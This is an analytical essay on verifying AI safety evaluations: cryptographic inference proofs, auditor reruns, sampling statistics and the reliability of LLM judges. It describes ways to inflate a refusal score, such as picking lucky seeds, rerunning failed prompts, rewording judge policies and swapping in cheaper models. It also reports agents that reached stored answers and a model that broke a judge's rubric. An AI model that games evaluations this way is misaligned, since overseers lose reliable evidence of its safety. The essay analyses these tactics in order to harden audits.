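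Song's system avoids the conversion by proving randomly chosen pieces of the computation that the server actually ran, allowing for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic shortcuts, such as switching to a cheaper model, make much more than half of the computation incorrect. So far Song has tested the method on complete models of up to 4 billion parameters, and ran only a few checks on the largest.

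*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster check with a weaker guarantee. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older method. The developer also has to reveal some of the weights.

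The strict rule, read literally, would exclude all of these proofs because the checker never reruns the computation. It would reject even a proof that every token follows from the committed model, which is what a replay is supposed to establish. A sensible version of the rule would accept a full proof as equivalent to a replay, provided the software is sound. That condition matters because, according to Pogorelec, FlashProve's developers won't promise that their paper, their formally verified protocol and the code that runs all match.

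### Giving an auditor the weights

The most direct option is to let a trusted auditor rerun the test on a copy of the model. If the developer logged the batch sizes and the rest of the setup, the auditor can aim for an exact match. Otherwise, the auditor needs a way to tell harmless rounding differences from real discrepancies.

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a method for outsiders to check a run of a secret model. It relies on the seeded Gumbel noise that servers add to each token's score when sampling.

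1. The developer and the auditor agree on the model, the settings and the seed, and the developer generates the replies.
2. The auditor feeds each prompt and its complete reply into a trusted copy of the model. This gives the scores at every position in one pass, often three to five times faster than generating the text.
3. The auditor uses the seed to recreate the noise, adds it to the scores, and finds the token that should have won at each position.
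4. The auditor compares this expected token with the one in the record. If they differ, the auditor measures how far the recorded token fell short.
5. The auditor averages the shortfalls over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest.

If ℓ is a token's score, *g* its noise and *T* the temperature, the shortfall is

δ = (ℓ_expected + *T*·*g*_expected) − (ℓ_recorded + *T*·*g*_recorded).

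Suppose the temperature is 1. The token "cannot" has a score of 5.00 and noise of 0.30, for a total of 5.30, while "can" has 4.40 and 0.88, for a total of 5.28, so the auditor expects "cannot". If the record has "can", the shortfall is only 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the record has a token with a total of 2.10, the shortfall is 3.20, and something other than rounding must have caused it.

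The auditor scores the recorded text instead of generating new text, so a single changed token doesn't make everything after it diverge, as it can in an ordinary replay.

Karvonen and colleagues tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. Some runs were honest but used different GPUs or software, and in others the experimenters changed something on purpose. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. The method detected weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.)

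Smaller changes took more text to detect. 8-bit compression of the model's stored working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the largest model, the standard score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the auditor's hardware and software matched the developer's, but not when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

A refusal test with 400 replies of 100 tokens each provides 40,000 tokens, so an auditor should easily notice if the developer used a compressed model throughout. A single doctored transcript is harder to catch, because the method needed roughly 100 to 500 tokens to detect even a wrong seed, and many refusals are shorter than that.

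Token-DiFR requires the auditor to have the model's weights, so the public can use it only on open models. If they can't set the seed, they can ask for replies at temperature zero, where the sampling noise disappears. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the proper model for those requests and a worse one for the rest.

### How many records to check

An auditor doesn't have to rerun everything. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor picks *k* of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of being genuine, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

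1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks will catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 0.96. The archive's size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an auditor can check a log of ten million conversations with the same 3,200 reruns.

Random checks work even better for a refusal test, because a developer has to falsify many transcripts to change the score much. Raising a true rate of 90% to 94% means altering 16 of the 400 transcripts, and 100 random checks would have about a 98% chance of catching at least one. If the developer altered only four, raising the rate by one percentage point, the same number of checks would catch at least one about two times in three. With a test this small, the auditor may as well rerun all 400.

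The formula assumes that the developer commits to the records before learning which ones the auditor will pick, and that the auditor recognises a false record when rerunning it. If the auditor recognises a false record only with probability *q*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*k*. With *q* at one half, the probability that the 3,200 checks catch at least one false record is about 0.80 instead of 0.96, and getting back to 0.96 takes twice as many checks.

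### Exact or approximate matching

Requiring an exact match makes *q* equal to 1 for any record whose output differs from what the model would have produced. With approximate matching, someone has to decide how much variation to allow. Karvonen and colleagues found that one widely used program, running the correct model, differed from the reference about as much as a model with a compressed memory did. They left that program out of their main baseline, and they acknowledge that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable.

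Unexplained variation also makes some concealment possible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* argues that statistical checks can limit this concealment but not eliminate it.

Honest developers will fail an exact-match check whenever the record is incomplete or the auditor's set-up differs from theirs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore expect statistical checks to remain necessary, because real services use several types of GPU and custom software. For a published refusal rate, the most likely problems are a different model snapshot, a compressed model or an altered system prompt. These usually affect the whole test, and approximate matching can detect them from a few thousand tokens if the change is large enough to matter. Exact matching is worth the extra record-keeping when the checker has strong reasons to distrust the developer, or when the dispute concerns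 a few short transcripts.

### Runs that nobody reports

All of these methods start from a run that the developer chose to disclose. Suppose a developer writes five sets of 400 harmful prompts, tests the model on each, and publishes only the set on which the model refused 94% of the prompts. The hash, the hardware certificate, the proof and the auditor's rerun would all be valid, but none would reveal the other four sets. Logs from protected hardware don't solve this, because the developer can do its trial runs on an ordinary machine.

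These methods also don't make a badly chosen test valid. Testing agents leaves a further gap, because Song explicitly excludes the truth of the tools' responses from what the system proves. An agent could therefore pass a safety test in a fake environment that made the dangerous action impossible, and the proof would still verify.

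## Does the rule exclude tests that rely on random sampling?

Customers mostly use language models at temperatures above zero, so a safety test that copies their conditions has to sample replies at random. The strict rule allows this because recorded seeds make the sampling repeatable. If a tester publishes the seeds for 300 sampled replies and the record of the set-up, a third party can reproduce all 300 bit for bit.

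The rule excludes sampled tests whose random draws nobody recorded. A tester who forgot to save the seeds can't recover them, though anyone with access to the weights can usually run the test again at little cost. Agents in changing environments are a harder case because they encounter chance events that no seed controls. For a model that simply answers prompts, following the rule takes little more than some extra record-keeping.

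Even if others can rerun a test exactly, its result can be a poor guide to how the model behaves, depending on how many replies the tester sampled, at what temperature, and who chose the random seeds.

### A model that fails 2% of the time

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time. If a tester draws one reply with a fixed seed, there is a 98% chance that it will be safe, and a safe reply will be safe again on every exact rerun. An auditor who reruns the test a thousand times can be sure that the model wrote the reply, but learns nothing more about how often the model gives a harmful one.

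Suppose each reply has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the tester draws 300 replies with 300 different seeds. The probability that all of them are safe is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the test has about a 99.8% chance of finding at least one harmful reply.

If all 300 replies are safe, the tester can also put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of 300 safe replies is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives roughly the same limit.

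| Replies drawn, all safe | Chance of this result if the true rate is 2% | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 55% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Replaying the 300 replies leaves the bound at 1%, while drawing 300 new ones and finding them all safe would halve it. Even 1% is a weak guarantee for a popular product, since it allows up to 10,000 harmful answers per million such requests. A tester would need about 3 million safe replies to show that the rate was below one in a million. Users can also try again. At a failure rate of 2%, someone who asks 35 times has about an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

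### The margin of error

Most refusal tests put many prompts to the model once each, instead of repeating one prompt. Testers usually express the uncertainty in the score as a standard error, which estimates how much the score would vary if someone repeated the whole test with newly chosen prompts and new replies. Much of the current advice goes back to Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). When each answer scores 1 or 0 and the average over *n* prompts is *p*, the standard error is

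√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A model that refuses 376 of 400 prompts scores 94%, with a standard error of 1.19 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 91.7% to 96.3%.

Two things contribute to this uncertainty: which prompts the tester happened to choose, and which replies the model happened to give. Miller separates them in a formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error. If the tester draws *K* replies to each prompt, it is

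(Var(*x*) + E[σ²]/*K*)/*n*.

Here *x* is the model's true refusal rate on a given prompt, Var(*x*) measures how much that rate differs between prompts, and E[σ²] is the average variance of a single reply's score. Drawing more replies per prompt reduces only the variance that comes from the replies. If refusal rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, four replies per prompt would halve the total variance, but no number of replies could reduce it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further would require more prompts.

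An exact replay keeps both the prompts and the replies, so it can't reveal either kind of uncertainty. New seeds show how much the replies vary, but new prompts are needed to show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who says that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests is making a claim about harmful requests in general, but a replay can confirm only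 the score on the 400 prompts.

The same work shows that an average score can hide how consistent a model's answers are. Its statistical model separates inconsistent answers to the same question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to any one question were more consistent for word problems about small tables than for questions about whether an argument was logically valid. A tester would need to record more than one answer per question to see this difference.

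The simple formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but often they aren't. Test designers often write several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses a standard correction from survey research. If the prompts come in groups of average size *m*, and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). Suppose the 400 prompts are 100 requests in four wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 2.5 times as large, and the 95% interval widens to about 90.3–97.7%. Miller measured a bigger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the corrected standard error was 1.34 instead of 0.44. The usual corrected standard errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than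 about 50 groups.

Small tests need different formulas. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked the ordinary interval on simulated tests whose true answers they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails if the model refuses all 300 prompts, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero and the interval has no width, as if the test had proved that the model always refuses. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays sensible even when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. After zero failures in 300, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to about 1.3%. (The 1% bound above is slightly lower because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.) For small tests with grouped questions, they found that even the corrected standard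 errors fail, and they prefer a Bayesian model of the groups.

A checker can also use these formulas to test whether two runs differ by more than chance would explain. If the two laboratories that reported 94% and 88% for what they believed was the same model each used 400 independent prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(1.19² + 1.62²), or about 2.0 points, so the 6-point gap is three standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about 0.3% of the time, so the laboratories should look for a difference in their set-ups. If they used the same prompts, Miller advises comparing the results prompt by prompt, which is more sensitive because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. An LLM judge may add variation to either score.

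These statistical methods are not new. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing such tests, describes all its methods as decades old. But in early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for AI testing as "only beginning to emerge", and the guide NAAIMES published in July does not cover how to interpret results.

### Choosing a lucky seed

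Publishing the best score from several seeds inflates the result more when the test is noisier and the developer tries more seeds. In the earlier example, picking the best of ten added about 1.8 points. Suppose instead that the score varies from seed to seed with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the developer tries 50 seeds. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score would be about 4.5 points too high. A model that refuses 88% of harmful requests would appear to refuse about 92.5%.

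A confidence interval doesn't help, because the formula is valid only if nobody selected the run for its score. The developer would report a margin of 3.9 points on either side, and the interval would miss the true rate about 72% of the time. Each additional seed tends to add less exaggeration than the last, and trying 100 would raise the total only to about 5 points. A larger test partly protects against this, since four times as many prompts would halve both the standard error and the exaggeration.

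The developer can get a much higher score by choosing a separate seed for each prompt. Suppose the model has a 94% chance of refusing each of the 400 prompts. The first run produces about 24 failures. The developer reruns those 24 with new seeds, which leaves one or two failures, and then reruns those. After roughly 26 extra replies, the developer probably has a perfect score, and all 400 transcripts will pass an exact replay. I can't think of an easier way to cheat on a safety test, and the strict rule as it stands allows it.

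The remedy is to stop developers from choosing the seeds. The simplest way is to fix the seeds in advance, for example by requiring everyone to use the numbers 1 to 400. But a developer who knows the seeds can vary something else. Adding a full stop to the system prompt, for instance, shifts the model's probabilities slightly, which can change the replies much as a new seed would. A developer could even train the model to pass with those seeds.

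Drawing the seeds from a public source can stop a developer from picking seeds that give a favorable result, but the developer must commit to the test before the seeds are known. The commitment covers the model snapshot, the prompts, the settings, the scoring method and a formula for turning a public random number into seeds. The public source then releases a number that nobody could have predicted, and the developer runs the test once. A dishonest developer might still make 50 commitments and reveal only the one with the best result, so the commitments should go into a register that outsiders can read.

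A checker who tries other seeds afterwards doesn't need many. If each run has a standard error of 2 points, the average of ten fresh runs would usually be within about 1.3 points of the model's true score on those prompts, which is close enough to reveal an exaggeration of 4.5 points. The strict rule would also allow the new runs as evidence, as long as the checker recorded the seeds.

### Testing only at temperature zero

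A tester could avoid the problem of seeds by setting the temperature to zero. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that this makes models look safer than they are. A test at temperature zero covers only one of the many replies a model could give. If that reply is safe, the test records no risk for the prompt, however likely harmful replies are. Users sample from the whole range and can regenerate an answer. If 1% of the replies to a prompt are harmful, a user who draws 16 replies has about a 15% chance of seeing a harmful one.

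Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation, and one of his examples shows how this can bias a score. Suppose a model answers in one word, and its probability of refusing is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across the prompts. At temperature 1, it refuses 67% of the time on average. At temperature zero, it refuses every prompt for which refusal is the more likely answer, so the refusal rate rises to 75% even though the model hasn't changed.

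Joshi and colleagues compared the two approaches on prompts designed to get harmful answers, including direct requests from public test sets and the same requests disguised as stories or role-play. They report how often a model's single reply at temperature zero was harmful and how often at least one of eight sampled replies was.

| Model | One reply at temperature zero | At least one of eight sampled replies |
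|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

The models that look safest at temperature zero have the largest share of hidden risk. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 25 of the 28 percentage points come from prompts on which the temperature-zero reply was safe.

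These figures need some caution, because the caption describes the pattern as occurring "in our simulations", and elsewhere the paper says that many models reach only 10–30% with 16 or 32 samples, which is lower than most of its own results for eight. The comparison is also uneven, because the sampled model gets eight chances to fail and the model at temperature zero gets only one. If every prompt carried the same risk, a harm rate of about 4% per sampled reply from DeepSeek-R1-Distill would produce the 28%, and that is close to the 3% at temperature zero. The single-reply rate would be higher if the risk were concentrated in certain prompts, as the paper says it is. So the table is better evidence for drawing many replies than for an effect of temperature.

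Joshi and colleagues also examine one prompt in detail. The reply at temperature zero was safe, but 3 of the 16 replies in the set were harmful, which suggests a failure rate of about 19%. With so few replies, the Wilson interval runs from about 7% to 43%. They chose this prompt as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Testing at temperature zero can miss abilities as well as failures. On a task where summaries had to follow several instructions on length, content and style, Llama-3 succeeded 48% of the time at temperature zero and 64% when it could sample eight candidates. A test for dangerous skills run at temperature zero could therefore underestimate what a persistent user would get from a model.

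All this is a good reason to test at the temperature customers use, but it doesn't count against recording the seeds. The argument appears to conflict with exact replay because Joshi and colleagues include "no sampling" in their definition of bitwise determinism, a condition that recorded seeds make unnecessary. They also recommend fixed random seeds and accept exact replay for forensic analysis and scientific audits. The practical danger is that a badly written rule would encourage developers to test at temperature zero because that is the easiest way to comply.

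### Right once or right every time

Even at the right temperature, one reply per prompt shows little about how consistent a model is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency in 18 models from leading developers. Their test has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. Most people find the questions easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

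The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their consistency scores, which required correct answers on repeated attempts and on all four versions, averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. Across all 18 models, the gap between this last score and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

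Some of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time would give four independent right answers in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about refusals. But a refusal test with only one try per harmful request has the same weakness, since an attacker can reword or repeat a request and needs only one success.

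Recording the random seeds would make a consistency score as replayable as any other. But outsiders would still have trouble replaying the one from Humanity's First Exam, because Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private, partly so that they don't leak into training data (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Under the strict rule, the published scores would count only if a third party could use the private questions too.

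## Can verdicts from LLM judges count?

A tester who has reproduced all 400 replies still has to decide which of them are refusals. In most safety tests, an LLM judge does this. Its prompt contains the transcript and a rubric, which is a written policy on what counts as safe. The judge writes a verdict, often with a short explanation, and the test software extracts the verdict. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy under which the verdict depends on the category of harm and its severity. A neutral sentence about the history of discrimination against women belongs to the category "violence and hate", but its severity is low, so the right verdict is "safe".

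Testers use LLM judges mainly because human raters are expensive and slow, as Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) of RAND explain in *Judge Reliability Harness*. Some attacks on a model's safeguards sample up to 10,000 replies to a single prompt, which is too many for people to read.

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same transcript when it is run again, disagree with other judges, or give the same wrong verdict every time. Exact replay can prevent only the first of these problems.

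### How often judges change their minds

Ayyagari, whose study lost a Gemini snapshot partway through, ran four judges at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. Each judge assessed the same stored answers from ten models ten times. On two of the three benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges decided whether a model's answer was better than a reference answer. On the third, MT-Bench, they scored answers from 1 to 10.

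Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the judge's verdicts on an item differ, averaged over the items. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If a judge prefers answer A in eight runs and answer B in two, the verdicts differ in 8 × 2 = 16 pairs, so the flip rate for that item is 36%.

| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
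| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Most verdicts stayed the same across runs. The main judge's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and in those comparisons, about 40% of the pairs of runs gave different verdicts. The true rates may be higher because Ayyagari didn't prevent the platform from returning cached verdicts.

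Safety judges change their verdicts about as often. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) had four small judges and one leading model read transcripts of AI agents three times each at temperature zero. By the same formula, flip rates ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

This matters less for a total score than for a single verdict. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on *n* items with an average flip rate *f*, and the flips are independent across items, the score has a standard deviation of √(*f*/2*n*) from the judge alone. With a flip rate of 5% and 400 transcripts, that is 0.8 percentage points, somewhat less than the 1.2 points that can come from randomness in the tested model's replies. Ayyagari's main judge ranked the same models in the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. But with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top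 three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

A judge that gave the same verdict every time wouldn't have made the rankings much more precise. Of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the main judge's Arena-Hard ranking, six were too close to separate statistically. Ayyagari repeated the calculation with the judge's inconsistency averaged out, and six were still too close, because 500 prompts are too few to tell such similar models apart.

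Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how temperature affects the flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict. Two OpenAI judges compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. By this measure, the eight-to-two split above counts as 20% instead of 36%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Ayyagari's.

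Yagubyan attributes the verdict flips that remain at temperature zero to the arithmetic of a shared server. But in the main experiment, Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. If the temperature-zero runs were shuffled too, some of the flips may come from judges that favour whichever answer comes first. Fixing the order would prevent these flips, but the judges would still favour the first answer.

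### When judges disagree

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that one would expect, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. The main judge reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs. Only 8 held in every run of every judge, so adding judges from a second developer eliminated a third of the main judge's consistent results. The test was strict, and one of the four lost orderings failed in just one of Sonnet 4.5's ten runs. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank itself above a Qwen model. That looks like favouritism, though Ayyagari notes that a length limit had cut off some answers, which may have affected the judges differently.

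When LLM judges assess safety, their verdicts can differ from one judge to another much more than any one judge's verdicts vary between reruns. In the study by Weng and colleagues, pairs of judges agreed on between 63% and 88% of the transcripts. A developer who publishes one judge's score could therefore get a very different score from another judge, and both scores might be exactly reproducible.

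### Stable but wrong

An LLM judge can be consistent and still be biased and inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports on about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, agreed with itself almost perfectly, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1. Qwen saw every pair of answers in both orders, so without bias it would have picked each position half the time, but it picked its favoured position 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers, it matched the human label on only 64.5% of items.

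Of the 16 judges given both tests, only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined high stability with a large position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias. Most safety judges are given one transcript at a time, so this bias doesn't arise, but a high test-retest score doesn't show whether their verdicts are right either.

Raw agreement with people can mislead too. If 94% of the transcripts are refusals, a judge that calls everything a refusal will agree with human raters 94% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

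κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that always answers "refusal", both are 0.94, so κ is zero. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a κ of only about 0.5. Chance can't explain all of that drop. If chance agreement is one-third, as they assume, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and κ probably includes them.

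Weng and colleagues looked for a different error by rewriting the safety policy without changing its meaning. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the same prohibitions, exceptions and thresholds. The researchers then measured how often verdicts changed after a rewrite, and subtracted how often they changed when the policy stayed the same. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front had the largest effect, an increase of 9.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Averaged over three kinds of rewrite, the increases for the four small judges ranged from 1.1 to 7.6 points, and the smallest could be due to chance.

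Between 18% and 43% of these judges' flips occurred on clear cases after rewrites that should have made no difference. Such flips were a much smaller share of all verdicts. Half of the eligible transcripts were clear cases by design, and some of the flips were ordinary variation between runs. The leading model, GPT-5.6-sol, flipped no more often after a rewrite than on an identical rerun, yet 31% of its flips were of this kind.

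The same judges did respond to real changes in policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". No harmless rewrite changed nearly as many, so Weng and colleagues overstate their case when they describe the two effects as comparable in strength. Still, a shift of a few percentage points from harmless rewording is enough to matter for a refusal rate. A developer could try several wordings of the policy and publish the most flattering result, just as it could choose a favorable random seed.

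Other changes of policy have less effect. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, including three built for safety work, with instructions that departed from usual ideas of safety and might, for example, allow sexual content. The judges mostly kept to the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training. A company with an unusual policy, such as a service for journalists who write about violence, may therefore get stable verdicts that reflect the judge's training instead of the company's policy.

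Attacks on a model's safeguards are especially hard to judge. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, gathered human labels for 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a balanced subset, four other safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

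That result doesn't apply to all safety tests, because a judge had already flagged every reply in the set, and replies that one judge gets wrong are likely to be hard for others. Because the set includes only flagged replies, the labels also can't be used to count the harmful replies that the first judge missed. But the result does reveal a problem with attacks that generate thousands of replies and keep the one a judge rates most harmful. The more replies an attack generates, the more likely the judge is to mistake a harmless one for a harmful one.

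Judges also miss violations. Dev and colleagues edited 16 transcripts of AI agents so that each contained a violation, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14, but was more likely than Opus to flag transcripts edited to comply with the rubric. With so few transcripts, the 95% Wilson interval for Opus's detection rate runs from 44% to 86%.

### Scoring by fixed rules

A tester can avoid most of the replay problem by replacing the judge with a fixed rule, such as a search for "I can't help with that". But this search only matches words, so it will count "I can't help with that officially, but here is how people do it" as a refusal, and it will miss a refusal that politely changes the subject.

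*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a rule of this kind in software that reviews contracts. The rule compared the words an agent quoted with the words a human reviewer had marked, and divided the number of shared words by the number that appeared in either passage. The answer passed if the result was at least 0.5. Suppose the reviewer marks a clause with 60 distinct words and the agent quotes only the 25 that matter. The score is 25/60, or about 0.42, so the answer fails even though it is correct.

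Fixed rules in the surrounding software can also cause errors. Wahi had one language model rewrite a judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to human ratings of code. In one attempt, the model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer parse the judge's replies, so it gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. Because human ratings clustered around 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The software then selected the broken judge as the best version, a mistake that could occur even if every step were deterministic.

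Wahi still recommends fixed rules, but for narrower jobs. In the resulting system, an LLM reviews each proposed change, and mechanical checks can reject a change the LLM approved. For example, they check whether the output still has the right format and whether the pass rate has dropped. Over about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Another safeguard is a test case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. On one set, agents that had found the stored answers scored 100% (47 out of 47), compared with 68.1% when they couldn't reach the files.

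This is one engineer's account of contract and code review, based on sets of 9 to 100 cases, mostly run once, with models from one family. Wahi also lists faults that no mechanical check fixes, such as a judge that gave an agent a failing grade for flagging an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon. In safety testing, fixed rules should work best when the claim is about a definite event, such as whether an agent deleted a file or sent a payment. A rule can't determine whether a chemistry answer gives real help to someone planning an attack, because that depends on what the answer means.

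### What would make a verdict admissible

At a minimum, a developer should store every verdict with the transcript, the rubric and the judge's exact version and settings, so that others can rescore the test. The strict rule also requires that others can rerun the judge and get the same verdicts.

An open-weight judge run deterministically would satisfy the rule for the scoring step. Rerunning the judge is easier than rerunning the tested model, because the judge can be public even when the model is secret. But testers may have to use a weaker judge. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured a κ of 0.72 for Kimi K2.5, the highest of any open-weight model they tried, and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the judges that did badly on the attack replies, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier, also have public weights. A rule that accepted their verdicts but excluded those of a better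 closed model would make some safety scores less accurate.

A tester can run a closed judge several times and publish the flip rate (how often its verdict changes) along with the formula used to calculate it. A third party could then reproduce the result statistically, but couldn't replay it exactly. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. In Yagubyan's data at temperature 1, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs weren't always enough.

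Repeated runs can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, so a second judge from a different developer is often more useful than a sixth run of the first. Weng and colleagues found that rewording the policy led different judges to change their verdicts on mostly different transcripts, so a panel of judges should cancel out some of these errors. A panel won't help when all the judges make the same mistake, such as accepting any reply that sounds responsible.

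To find shared mistakes, people have to label a sample of the transcripts. The strict rule would exclude those labels, because a person's label isn't the output of a recorded computation and nobody can replay it. This works against the rule's purpose, since it would still admit verdicts from a judge that is always wrong, but not the evidence that exposes the error.

### Correcting a harm rate

With enough human labels, a tester can also correct the score. Let θ be the true share of harmful replies, *t* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of safe replies that it flags. The judge will flag a share

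*p* = *t*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to LLM judges.

Take the familiar test with 400 replies, and suppose that the judge flags 24 as harmful, or 6%. Human checks show that it misses 30% of harmful replies, so *t* is 0.70, and that it flags 1% of safe ones. The corrected harm rate is

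(0.06 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01) = 0.0725, or about 7.2%.

That means there were 29 harmful replies, not the 24 that the judge flagged. The judge caught about 20 of the 29, missed about 9, and wrongly flagged about 4 others. The refusal rate falls from 94% to about 92.8%.

The corrected harm rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the replies are safe. If the judge flagged 4% of safe replies instead of 1%, the corrected harm rate would be only 3%. Suppose the 1% came from two errors among 200 safe replies that people had checked. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate then runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, and that uncertainty alone puts the harm rate between about 3.7% and 8.2%. The correction also magnifies sampling error because it divides by *t* − *f*, which in this example raises the standard error from 1.19 to about 1.7 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty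 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close, as they are for a judge that performs near chance.

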